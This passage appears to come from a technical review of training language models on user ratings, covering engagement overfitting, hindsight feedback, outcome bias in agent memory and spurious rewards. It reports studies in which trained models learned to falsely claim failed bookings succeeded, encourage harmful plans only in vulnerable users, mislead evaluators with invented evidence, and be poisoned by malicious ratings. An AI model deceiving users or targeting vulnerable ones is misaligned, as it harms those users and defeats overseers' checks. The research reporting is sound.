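The ratio of positive to negative ratings also varies with the kind of conversation. Suppose 90% of ratings in romantic role-play are positive but only 50% in requests for images. A reward model can then predict ratings fairly well by recognising the kind of conversation, without learning what makes a reply good. Comparing several replies to the same message removes much of this error, because the conversation so far affects all their scores equally. A reply that steers the user towards role-play could still score higher for doing so.

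The last reason is that the user's mood can be a confounder, since it affects both how the model writes and how the user rates. A user who was delighted three turns ago may rate whatever comes next highly, and an annoyed one may rate a good recovery poorly. Nie and colleagues found that their reward models gave too much weight to the mood of earlier turns and too little to the latest reply.

Before releasing its twelfth version, the team checked how often its reward models scored the new version's replies above the old one's. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored the new replies higher 70.7% of the time, against 50–65% for successful versions, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, a measure of how deeply people engaged fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that the version had overfitted, meaning it had learned the peculiarities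 of its reward model. The team now aims for new replies to score higher about 60% of the time and treats anything above 65% as unsafe.

After this failure, Nie and colleagues kept the predicted user reactions only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies, from which they chose fine-tuning examples. Ranking applies weaker pressure because it can only select replies that existing models already write. Some drift also had causes other than ratings. In one run, the average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 even though the team hid all emojis from the reward model, because the model being trained was copying the style of earlier messages.

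*CharacterFlywheel* reports that seven of the eight versions released to the public improved engagement. Engagement is a reasonable goal for entertainment, but people can spend longer with a product that does them no good, and the paper does not measure whether users were better off.

### Learning which users can be swayed

The failures above affect the average user, but training on approval can also teach a model to treat some users differently, as Williams and colleagues showed in 2024. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Each round, the model held new conversations, another language model rated them, and the researchers trained the model on those ratings.

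Researchers trained a model on user ratings in four settings. In one, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In a setting modelled on therapy, users expressed a strong wish to do something harmful, such as using drugs, and rated the model well if it supported them. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds. In the other two settings, it learned to play down the risks of harmful actions and to agree with extreme political views.

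Williams and colleagues studied therapy-like conversations in which only some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful tactics could win their approval. The rest rewarded sound advice, since it is unrealistic to assume that everyone rewards bad encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged their harmful plans, while behaving properly with the other 98%. This happens because a model that can tell the two groups apart gets the most reward by giving each what it likes. Good behaviour with the majority therefore does not limit how it treats the minority.

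Such harm is hard to see in an average. If 2% of users are affected, the share of satisfied users can change by at most 2 percentage points, and in this case it rises. The sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% gameable users.

Two remedies helped only partly. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, although it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about success, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

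The users were simulated, and their profiles included traits such as gullibility, which made the vulnerable ones easy to spot. Williams and colleagues report that the result held without that explicit cue, and they found similar behaviour in larger models with up to 27 billion parameters. They did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons, but they cite a concurrent study in which models trained on human feedback misled real annotators in lower-stakes tasks. Annotators are usually anonymous to the model, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. A product with memory has much more information about the person rating it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that inappropriate agreement increased when they added user profiles is consistent with this, although it shows only that models adapt to people, not that they had learned to pick out vulnerable ones.

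### When the preference is the outcome

Approval is still a good guide in some cases. When a user asks for a birthday verse, a warmer tone or shorter answers, the user's liking may itself be the outcome. In that case, a developer who marks a reply down because expert raters prefer longer ones is replacing the user's taste with someone else's. This is paternalistic, and it also measures the wrong outcome. Users often know things about their own situation that no annotator can see.

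OpenAI also conceded in its first statement on the GPT-4o update that "a single default can't capture every preference". It already let users write their own instructions and planned to let them choose among several personalities. The experiments at Meta suggest why pooled ratings are a poor substitute for such choices. Nie and colleagues asked three annotators to judge which of two replies was more engaging. Training improved a reward model's accuracy by about 4 points on pairs where all three agreed, but by about 1 point at most when the test used one annotator's label chosen at random. They attribute the difference to noise in the labels. Some of that noise may be real disagreement about what is engaging, which a single reward would average away.

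Respecting users' preferences has limits, because a system can create those preferences, as when flattery makes a person want more flattery. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites user studies in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased, so their stated satisfaction did not reveal the sycophancy. A model's claim to act for the user's good does not protect the user either. When Williams and colleagues let their manipulative models reason before replying, the models almost always justified harmful encouragement by appealing to the user's well-being.

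A user's approval is a proxy for the outcome when the user could learn some fact about the result that would show their verdict to be mistaken. For example, a customer who is happy with a cancellation would change their mind on seeing the booking still active, so the developer should check the booking. If someone enjoys a verse, no record could show that they were wrong to enjoy it, so their preference is the outcome, provided that they have read the verse and are judging it for themselves.

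To use the test, a developer can write down, before any training, what observation would prove that an approved response failed. If that observation is practical to collect, it should determine the reward, and approval can guide style. If it is too expensive or slow to collect, approval remains a proxy, and the developer should limit how strongly the model is optimized for it. If the only possible evidence is the user's own later opinion, it makes sense to ask the user again after they have lived with the result.

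Many requests involve both preference and fact. When a customer asks for a letter demanding compensation from an airline, the customer decides how angry it should sound, but the flight number and the amount owed are matters of fact. Scoring tone and accuracy separately prevents a pleasing tone from making up for a wrong amount.

The same request can also call for different tests of success. When people share a poem and ask what the assistant thinks, some want encouragement and others want to know whether it is ready to send to a magazine. Praise may be a success for the first group, but the second could learn from an editor that the praise misled them. If the assistant can't tell which they want, it should ask, even though Nie and colleagues found that users seldom give a question a thumbs-up.

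## Feedback from people who have not checked the result

When a customer ticks "my problem is solved", they make a claim about their booking. The tick is unverified feedback because nobody has checked the claim, which can be false even if the customer is sincere. Thanking an agent is different because it expresses a feeling, which the customer can hardly be wrong about.

Many products use one button to collect both approval and reports of what happened. A thumbs-up after a cancellation request may mean "I liked how you handled this" or "the flight is cancelled", and the log does not record which. The difference matters for improving the feedback, because asking customers to be more critical may make their approval less generous but won't help them report on a booking they haven't checked.

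People report results they do not know, or misreport them, for four main reasons:

- The result is hidden. The airline's customer sees the conversation but not the database.
- The result has not happened yet. A refund takes ten days, but the closing form appears at once.
- Checking is too hard. A customer who asks for the cheapest route with two stops would need an evening to find out whether a cheaper one existed.
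- The report is false on purpose. A hotel owner might tell a travel assistant that a rival has closed. The owner knows the truth, but nobody has checked the claim on the system's behalf.

Access to the records lets people check hidden results, waiting lets them check delayed ones, and extra time or skill lets them check difficult ones, but none of these prevents people from lying in their feedback.

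### When only the agent can see the result

A customer who cannot see the booking usually relies on the agent's account of it. Suppose the agent claims success after a share a₁ of its successes and a share a₀ of its failures. Customers tick "solved" with probability p when it claims success and q when it admits failure. If they have no other information, then J, the gap between the rate of ticks after successes and after failures, is

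J = (a₁ − a₀) × (p − q).

The customer's report can therefore be no more informative than the agent's own claims. If p = 0.9, q = 0.1, and the agent claims success after all of its successes and 20% of its failures, J is 0.64. But each false claim raises the chance of a tick from 10% to 90%, so training on ticks increases a₀. If the agent ends up claiming success every time, J falls to 0 and the ticks carry no information about the bookings, even though the customers are as sincere as before.

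Training on ratings had this effect in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment. Lang and colleagues (2024) analysed a related problem in theory. According to *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), their analysis shows how training can reward a system for withholding information when its evaluators see only part of what it did.

A company can fix this by showing customers the booking record next to the form. But a company that can show the record can usually check it directly, without asking the customer whether the cancellation went through.

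### Ratings given before the result arrives

When the result lies in the future, even full access to today's records is not enough. Liang and colleagues point out that a rating at the end of a conversation is partly a forecast. Let U be the benefit that the person eventually gets. Then

instant rating ≈ average of U over the outcomes the person now expects,

hindsight rating ≈ average of U over outcomes that the assistant's words to the person cannot distort.

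An assistant can raise a person's immediate rating by giving better advice or by making the person more hopeful. False hope can do harm because people act on what they expect. A customer who believes a refund is certain may not file a claim before the deadline.

The obvious remedy is to ask later, but Liang and colleagues did not want to make real people live through bad decisions in order to collect training data. They simulated the consequences instead. In their main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper who is choosing between three products. It can see a table of each product's features, while the shopper cannot. Training then works as follows:

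1. A simulated shopper with a fixed requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, talks to the chatbot.
2. The shopper buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A separate language model works out what the shopper would discover, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution.
4. The shopper, now knowing this, compares the service with that of another chatbot.
5. Training makes the preferred chatbot's replies more likely.

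The standard method, used for comparison, skips step 3. In both cases a 70-billion-parameter model simulated the shopper, and each task had 10,000 training comparisons.

The researchers scored the real benefit as 1 for buying the cheapest product that met the shopper's requirement, proportionally less for a more expensive one that met it, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for a product that failed it. They scaled satisfaction from −1 to 1. A 7-billion-parameter chatbot trained on instant ratings reached a satisfaction of 0.97 and a benefit of −0.71. The same model trained with hindsight reached a lower satisfaction, 0.41, but a higher benefit, 0.18. In one test, two televisions had 8K resolution, and the cheapest television, at $1,010, had no stated resolution. The chatbot trained on instant ratings claimed that the cheapest one also had 8K, and the shopper bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight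 recommended the cheaper of the two 8K televisions.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a slightly larger model on 200 people. Each person received a requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy a product and rated the service out of 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Regret in the table is the share of buyers who chose to return the product.

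| Chatbot's training | First rating | Rating after the result | Real benefit | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings are almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to choose the chatbot that served its customers far better.

These participants made no real purchases and chose from a few fixed questions. The training ratings came from a simulated shopper, although in a separate check, a majority of 30 people preferred the same store as the simulated shopper in all ten scenarios.

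Hindsight also depends on what the person gets to see. In most of the experiments, buyers learned only about the product they had bought. One chatbot trained this way told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, when a $770 model had them too. The customer bought the $950 dishwasher, which did have adjustable racks, so owning it would not have revealed the mistake.

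Hindsight must also last long enough. Liang and colleagues prove a bound for the case where each later step counts for less by a factor γ. Stopping after N steps misstates the difference in benefit between two assistants by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards possible in one step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 with no hindsight, about 1.1 after 20 steps and about 0.05 after 50. For a refund due in ten days, a week of hindsight would miss the event that matters.

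The bound does not cover mistakes in the simulation. Liang and colleagues argue that such mistakes give the chatbot no incentive to lie, because its replies cannot change them. As evidence, they report that the benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12 when the small chatbot model simulated its own outcomes. But a wrong simulation can still reward bad advice. If simulated airlines always paid refunds on time, an agent would be rewarded for telling customers not to follow up. In the shop, the simulator could use the product table to avoid such errors. An airline would do better to ask real customers after the refund is due, even though the answers would arrive late and fewer people would reply.

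### Results that are too hard to check

People sometimes can't tell whether a result is right even when they can see it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training on human feedback makes wrong answers harder to catch. Their study became a standard reference, but later work has cast doubt on its main conclusion.

The researchers used two tasks. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers used untimed human judgements to establish the right answers to the questions and full sets of software tests to check the programs. Thirty-five people with experience of reading tasks judged the answers and had three minutes for each. Ten students who knew Python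 judged the programs, had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether the model's output came from before or after the training.

For the reading task, the reward came from one of two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, the researchers first observed that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so in training they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest official tests. This crude reward correlated more strongly with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

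| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. The evaluators seemed to be making an effort, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the new programs than on the old ones. In their comments, they found the trained model's invented evidence more convincing and its arguments more consistent. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

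In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the original paper's code and experiments. They report major bugs that made the training set-up unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking, and they think these may explain much of the result. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

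The rises in the table are therefore weak evidence about what ordinary training does. If the bugs affected only the training, the figures from before it are still informative. At that stage, careful people paid for accuracy accepted between 30% and 47% of wrong outputs when they had a few minutes for each. A user with less time and no such incentive is unlikely to do better. The correction covered one experiment, so it does not rule out the effect, and settling the question would take a new study with a sound training set-up.

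Answers from more recent models are no easier for people to check. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, wanted people to compare pairs of long answers to hard questions. They gave up after a small trial because the answers were too long for annotators to track every detail and the topics required too many kinds of expertise.

A person who checks part of a result can give good evidence about that part. For example, a programmer who runs a program on three inputs knows whether it worked on those three. Recording this as "the program is correct" would be a mistake, and storing the inputs with the verdict would be more accurate.

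### False reports on purpose

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a malicious user who could only send messages and rate replies could use those ratings to change what a model told everyone. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models with simulated logs of user feedback. Their result is evidence against what companies often assume, which is that a malicious rating will disappear among thousands of honest ones.

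When 200 of 2,000 training ratings came from the attacker, the model endorsed a false claim about an invented animal on 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. The model also wrote insecure code in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Its score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a company that relied on such tests before release would not have noticed these changes.

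Honest ratings gave little protection. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the malicious ratings all favour the same claim, while the ordinary ones concern other subjects and do not counteract them. If only one person rates answers about an obscure hotel, that person's ratings determine what the model learns about it, however many people rate other things.

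The effect on facts was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. It mostly gave the same answers as before training, and even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, it repeated the false claims only 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to teach, perhaps because the model could already write it. A second training method also produced a much smaller shift. Nobody has shown that the attack works on a commercial product, whose owner may filter ratings in ways outsiders cannot see.

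Hillel and colleagues informed major model providers and called for feedback audits and better data cleaning, but they did not test any defence. Because they found that the number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share, a company could start by limiting how many ratings from one account enter each round of training. With a limit of five, an attacker would need 20 accounts to supply 100 ratings. The company could also look for clusters of ratings that favour the same unusual claim, and keep its model from learning any factual claim from ratings until someone has confirmed it elsewhere.

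Confirming claims also protects against honest mistakes. If hundreds of sincere users reward the same misconception, their ratings push the system toward it, just as an attacker's would. Limiting the number of ratings per account would not help, because no single user has sent many.

### What users know that a judge may miss

Users often have information that no automatic judge has, so the case for ignoring unverified reports is weaker than these failures suggest. A customer knows which of two flights they meant to cancel, and a programmer knows what happened when they ran the code. In 2025, Liu, Zhang and Choi found that comments from real conversations were a noisy signal, and that a model often did better by answering again from scratch. Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the comments were useful and the grading was at fault.

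The experiment started with 500 hard questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, and a strong model's answers to them. Another model made four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in total, each with a different kind of error, such as swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. It also wrote short complaints like those a user might send. Two models, one large and one small, then revised each answer with and without the complaint.

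The large model repaired 95.6% of the errors with a complaint that explained the fix, compared with 86.3% without it. The small model's rate rose from 49.2% to 80.8% in the detailed results, although the paper's summary gives 42.7% and 77.9%. Vaguer complaints helped less. Telling the model only that it was wrong raised the rate by about 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one.

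The researchers also took 1,000 complaints from real conversations, after a filter removed matters of personal taste, such as a request to make a recipe vegan. The revisions addressed 89% of the complaints for the large model, up from 70%, and 53% for the small one, up from 26%.

They then had a stronger model judge pairs of revisions in which only the one based on the complaint had fixed the problem. The judge preferred the repaired answer in 54.6% of cases when the large model had revised planted errors, and in 34% when the large model had revised answers after real complaints. Revisions made without a complaint tended to improve style, and the judge often favored the better style and overlooked the error. A developer who relied on this judge would have concluded that the complaints made answers worse.

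This evidence does not fully support the paper's title. When the same judge compared each original answer with its faulty copy, it preferred the original at least 96% of the time. It could evidently detect most of the errors when nothing else differed, so its later failure may be partly due to what it focused on. The complaints about the planted errors were also correct by design, because the same model made the changes and wrote the complaints. The experiment therefore measures how much a correct complaint helps, but not how often users are correct.

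The figures for real complaints are less certain. They measure whether a revision did what the user asked, so obeying a mistaken user would count as a success. Human annotators also agreed only weakly with these automatic verdicts, with a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The experiment did not train any model on the complaints, so it does not show whether the benefit would last.

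A complaint is often worth investigating even if the user hasn't checked the result. "You opened the wrong booking" is more useful than "solved" because it names something specific that the agent can quickly look up. The system can investigate the complaint without assuming it is true, and learn from it only if the records agree. Complaints also tend to start from something the user noticed, while a satisfied user may not have noticed a problem yet.

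### What could this person have observed, and when?

Before a system learns from a report, a developer can ask what the person had checked when they made it. If an agent tells a customer that their booking is cancelled and a refund is coming, a customer who ticks "solved" on the closing form has seen that message and perhaps nothing else, so the tick is evidence about the message. If the customer opens the booking the next day before ticking the box, the tick is evidence about the cancellation but still not about the refund. "The refund never came" is strong evidence on day 12 from someone who has checked their bank account. On day 3 it only shows that the customer is worried, because the refund may still be on its way.

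A product can ask people whether they have checked the result when it collects their feedback. A form can ask "Have you opened your booking since we spoke?" and the system can store the time of the reply and which records the customer had viewed. It can also wait until a refund is due before asking about it. These details take little effort to record, and developers can use them to discard reports from people who could not have known the result.

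People cannot reliably report more than they had the means to find out, which limits how much their reports can be worth. Having the means to check a result does not show that a person checked it or is telling the truth. To establish either, someone has to compare at least a sample of the reports with an independent record of what happened.

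## Coincidence and luck

Checking the booking database can confirm whether a cancellation went through. But a system that learns only from confirmed outcomes can still learn something false, because good decisions sometimes fail by chance and bad ones sometimes succeed. An improvement can also come from something other than the change credited with it.

*"Superstition" in the Pigeon* (1948), by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, describes the best-known example of accidental credit. Skinner put eight hungry pigeons in cages with a feeder that offered grain at regular intervals, whatever the birds were doing. Six of them developed habits distinct enough for two observers to count. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feeds, and another kept pushing its head into an upper corner of the cage. Skinner proposed that the food strengthened whatever movement a bird happened to be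 making when it was fed, so the bird was more likely to be making that movement at the next feed.

Later researchers doubted this explanation. Staddon and Simmelhag repeated the experiment in 1971, observing the birds more closely. Most of their pigeons ended up pecking in the last seconds before food, while turning and similar movements came earlier in the interval. If accidental pairings had shaped the behaviour, different birds should have had different habits at the moment of feeding. Timberlake and Lucas argued in 1985 that pigeons ordinarily make these movements when they expect food, so Skinner's birds may never have learned that turning brings grain. His explanation still fits basic reinforcement learning, in which Alice's mistakes on the football pitch are reinforced when her team-mate wins the match.

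### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker could have known. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students accounts of medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a doctor decides to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Students rated the decision higher when they read that the patient had survived than when they read that he had died, although the odds were the same in both versions. The students who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings.

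Results still matter. When nobody knows how good an option is, trying it is often the only way to find out. But it is a mistake to give one result too much weight, and the right weight can sometimes be calculated.

Suppose an agent can send invoices with either of two tools. Tool A succeeded in 270 of its last 300 runs and tool B in 180 of 300. The agent uses tool A, and it fails. If the agent began by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior), its estimate after s successes in n runs is

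(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Tool A's estimate was 271/302, or 0.897, before the failure and 271/303, or 0.894, after it. Tool B's estimate is 181/302, or 0.599. The failure closes only about 1% of the gap between them, so switching tools would be an error. Tool A would have to fail 151 times in a row before its estimate fell below tool B's.

This calculation assumes that failures are independent, so that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Nobody would go on believing that after 151 failures, or even after five. Some faults persist. A password expires, for example, and the tool fails every time until someone renews it. Suppose that tool A fails 10% of the time when it is working and always when it is broken, and that the chance of its being broken before the run was b. After one failure, that chance becomes

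b / (b + 0.1 × (1 − b)).

The next run succeeds with a probability of 0.9 times the chance that the tool is working.

| Chance of a lasting fault before the run | Chance after one failure | Tool A's chance of success next time | Better choice (tool B succeeds 60% of the time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 82% | Tool A |
| 5% | 34% | 59% | Tool B, just |
| 10% | 53% | 43% | Tool B |

Switching becomes the better choice once b exceeds about 4.8%. Even with b at 1%, a second failure in a row raises the chance of a fault from 9% to 50%, and the agent should then switch. The agent can't tell which case it is in from a total of 270 successes in 300 runs, but it might be able to from the order of the runs. Thirty failures scattered through the log point to passing errors, while three blocks of ten point to lasting faults.

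### Lessons written from a chance failure

Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether agents make this mistake when they write their own lessons. The paper is a single-author preprint that no outside human has reviewed, and language models did most of the work, including the design and drafting. But Nakayashiki published the plan, code and test material before collecting the main data.

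The experiment used 256 invented worlds. Each consists of a routine task, such as exporting data or sending invoices, and two tools that can do it at the same cost. A log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs shows that one succeeds 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%. The test has two steps:

1. A model reads a scripted account of the previous run, in which an agent used one of the tools and either succeeded or hit a passing error. It then writes a lesson, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system that has one instruction for successes and another for failures.
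2. A fresh session of the same model reads the log, the result of the previous run and one note from memory. It names the tool it would use first in the next run.

The note is either a lesson or, for comparison, an irrelevant fact about the task. Every reader has the full record and could check the lesson against it. Eleven models gave about 90,000 answers, and the table shows how often they chose the worse tool.

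| Note in memory | After the better tool failed by chance | After the worse tool succeeded by luck |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Lesson, ReasoningBank's instructions | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Lesson, writer also told to judge the decision | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| Lesson, one instruction for both results | 3.1% | 0.1% |

After a chance failure, the lesson raised the rate from 0.4% to 11.6%. A lesson that the model had written from a success of the same tool left the rate at 0.4%. The lesson from the failure also had almost no effect (0.2%) on readers who learned that the better tool had just succeeded. The rate rose only when readers had both the lesson from the failure and the report of the failure. Nakayashiki did not test a note that only repeated the failure as a fact, so part of the effect may come from mentioning the failure twice.

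Half of the logs stated that failures were independent one-off events. The lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points with those logs and 18.1 with the others. Only the smaller figure measures clear errors, because a lasting fault may be a reasonable explanation when the log doesn't rule one out, as in the table of faults above. Even then, the lesson added no evidence of a lasting fault, because its writer had no information that the model lacked.

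Models varied widely around this average. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after the better one failed, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%. Six of the eleven models showed a clear effect. One lesson by Claude Opus 5.5 described the failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". In three examples from other models where the lesson did change the reader's choice, it recommended switching tools after an error during a run, and the reader applied this advice at the start of the next run. Nakayashiki did not count how often that happened.

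Lucky successes had no such effect. The lesson changed the choice of tool by 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to +0.5. One possible reason is that, under ReasoningBank's instruction for failures, the writer must work out why the attempt failed and how to prevent it, and so has to assume that something was wrong. After a lucky success, the log still shows that the tool is unreliable. An agent without such a log might be easier to fool, but the experiment did not include one. A lesson from a success can do harm, as when *Hippo*'s web agent stored the advice to answer "N/A", although the cause there was a visible answer key.

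Nakayashiki tried two remedies. The first added three sentences asking the writer to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand. The second gave the same instruction after both successes and failures, and told the writer to say so if nothing needed to change. Both reduced the average effect, but neither worked for every model. With Mistral Large 4, the rate was 16.9% under the original instructions, 18.4% with the first remedy and 15.2% with the second. Every failure in the study was temporary, so it is unknown whether the remedies would also stop an agent from noticing a tool that had really broken.

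The study tests one lesson, read once, in a choice between two named tools that the model never runs. It does not estimate how often real agents face such choices or what happens as lessons accumulate. But it shows that screening a memory for suspicious commands would miss some misleading lessons. Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 almost never obeyed a planted note that told them to use the worse tool without giving a reason, yet lessons written from a chance failure led them to choose that tool in 12.5% and 10.5% of cases, respectively.

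### Why the best of many runs disappoints

Chance also misleads people who compare many results. An unusually good or bad result tends to be followed by one closer to the average, a pattern statisticians call regression to the mean. This happens because luck usually contributes to an extreme result and is unlikely to repeat.

Suppose an agent handles 100 tasks a week and completes 60 on average. After an unlucky week with only 50 successes, the developer adds a lesson to its memory. The agent is expected to complete 60 tasks the next week even if the lesson is useless, so the lesson seems to have added 10 successes. Because developers tend to intervene after bad weeks, useless fixes often look effective. If the developer had withheld a useless lesson from a random half of the tasks, both halves would have recovered equally on average.

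The best score from many attempts is partly luck, so it tends to fall on a retest. Suppose a developer tests 16 versions of an agent on 100 tasks each, and every version has a true success rate of 60%. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. The best of 16 scores lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 69%. On fresh tasks, it averages 60%.

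If the versions do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. The share that survives a new test is, on average,

Var(true rates) / (Var(true rates) + Var(noise)),

which is the same ratio that governed how much help comes with a gain in approval. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, the share is about 27%. The winner would score about 70% and have a true rate of about 63%. Picking the best version is still sensible, but its winning score overstates how good it is. The same applies to a lesson that a developer keeps because it came out best in one comparison, which is a reason to give it a separate trial.

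### When the same agent learns twice

Luck affects a learning agent's memory as well as its score. A lucky success on an early task can add a note to memory that changes how the agent handles the next task, whose result adds another note. Two copies of an agent with the same settings can therefore end up with quite different memories.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, with ReasoningBank and with Agent Workflow Memory, which stores reusable procedures from successful attempts. They ran each experiment three times, using website tasks from three test collections. The model that wrote the memories received the true result of every task, so false feedback cannot explain the variation.

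On 180 tasks involving GitLab, a site for sharing code, the best and worst runs of agents without memory differed by 4.4 percentage points. With ReasoningBank, the gap was 7.8 points. On 109 map tasks, the gap grew from 2.8 to 8.3 points. Across both memory systems and all 12 groups of tasks, the standard deviation between runs rose in 17 of 24 comparisons, fell in five and stayed the same in two. Each standard deviation is a rough estimate from only three runs, and both memory systems are compared with the same baseline runs, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the figure for any one group.

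This noise is large compared with the benefits. On WebArena, a set of 812 website tasks, ReasoningBank improved the average success rate by 1.5 points over an agent with no memory. The p-value was 0.23, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear in about 23% of such comparisons if memory had no effect. The ReasoningBank paper had reported a gain of 7.2 points, from 46.7% to 53.9%, on 684 of these tasks with an older model. Ye and colleagues, whose agent scored 55.3% without memory on the same number of tasks, suggest that such methods help less when the underlying model is stronger.

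The order of tasks matters too. Easier tasks tend to come first in the usual order, so the agent fills its memory with successes before it reaches hard tasks. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the WebArena tasks, the 1.5-point gain from ReasoningBank became a 4.5-point loss. In one shuffled order, Agent Workflow Memory lowered the success rate from 54.8% to 49.1%. A developer who had tested only the usual order might have credited the memory system with an improvement that depended on task order.

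Some of the losses may have occurred because the model that wrote the stored notes had no information that the agent could only use a web browser. Its notes often recommended calling a website's programming interface, which the agent could not do. Clearer descriptions of the environment, together with detailed scoring rules and feedback, recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling, but the causes of the rest are unknown.

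### Random rewards that seemed to teach mathematics

Researchers can also credit the wrong cause. A model's score can rise after training with a new reward even when the reward is unrelated to whether its answers are correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, by giving each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers that matched known wrong ones raised it by 24.1 points.

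A random reward has a J of 0, so on average training should favour neither right nor wrong answers. The gains were also limited to certain models. Most Llama models from Meta and OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI improved little or got worse with the same training. On AIME 2025, a competition whose questions appeared after these models were trained, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained at most 4.5 points from any of the imperfect rewards.

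One explanation is clipping, a rule that limits how much each training step can change the probability of a token. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 20% either way. A token with a probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6. Random rewards carry it past either limit about equally often, and the resulting corrections cancel out. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Such a token is corrected only when its probability falls too far, so random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to write.

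In a revised version from February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to this effect. They point in particular to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it cannot run the code. Before training, 60.9% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. Training on faulty rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. On this account, the random reward happened to strengthen a useful habit, and models without such a habit gained nothing.

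Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the role of clipping. When they trained the same model on random rewards, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the model's score often improved without clipping and could decline with it. They also calculate that clipping removes a part of the training signal at most one-seventeenth the size of the whole. This calculation is less persuasive than the training runs, because under random rewards the larger part of the signal averages out to zero, so a small, consistent push could matter more.

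A second explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's original training data. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly from the partial text. Llama3.1-8B's rates were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer test, the Qwen model's rates fell to 0% and 2%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that faulty rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

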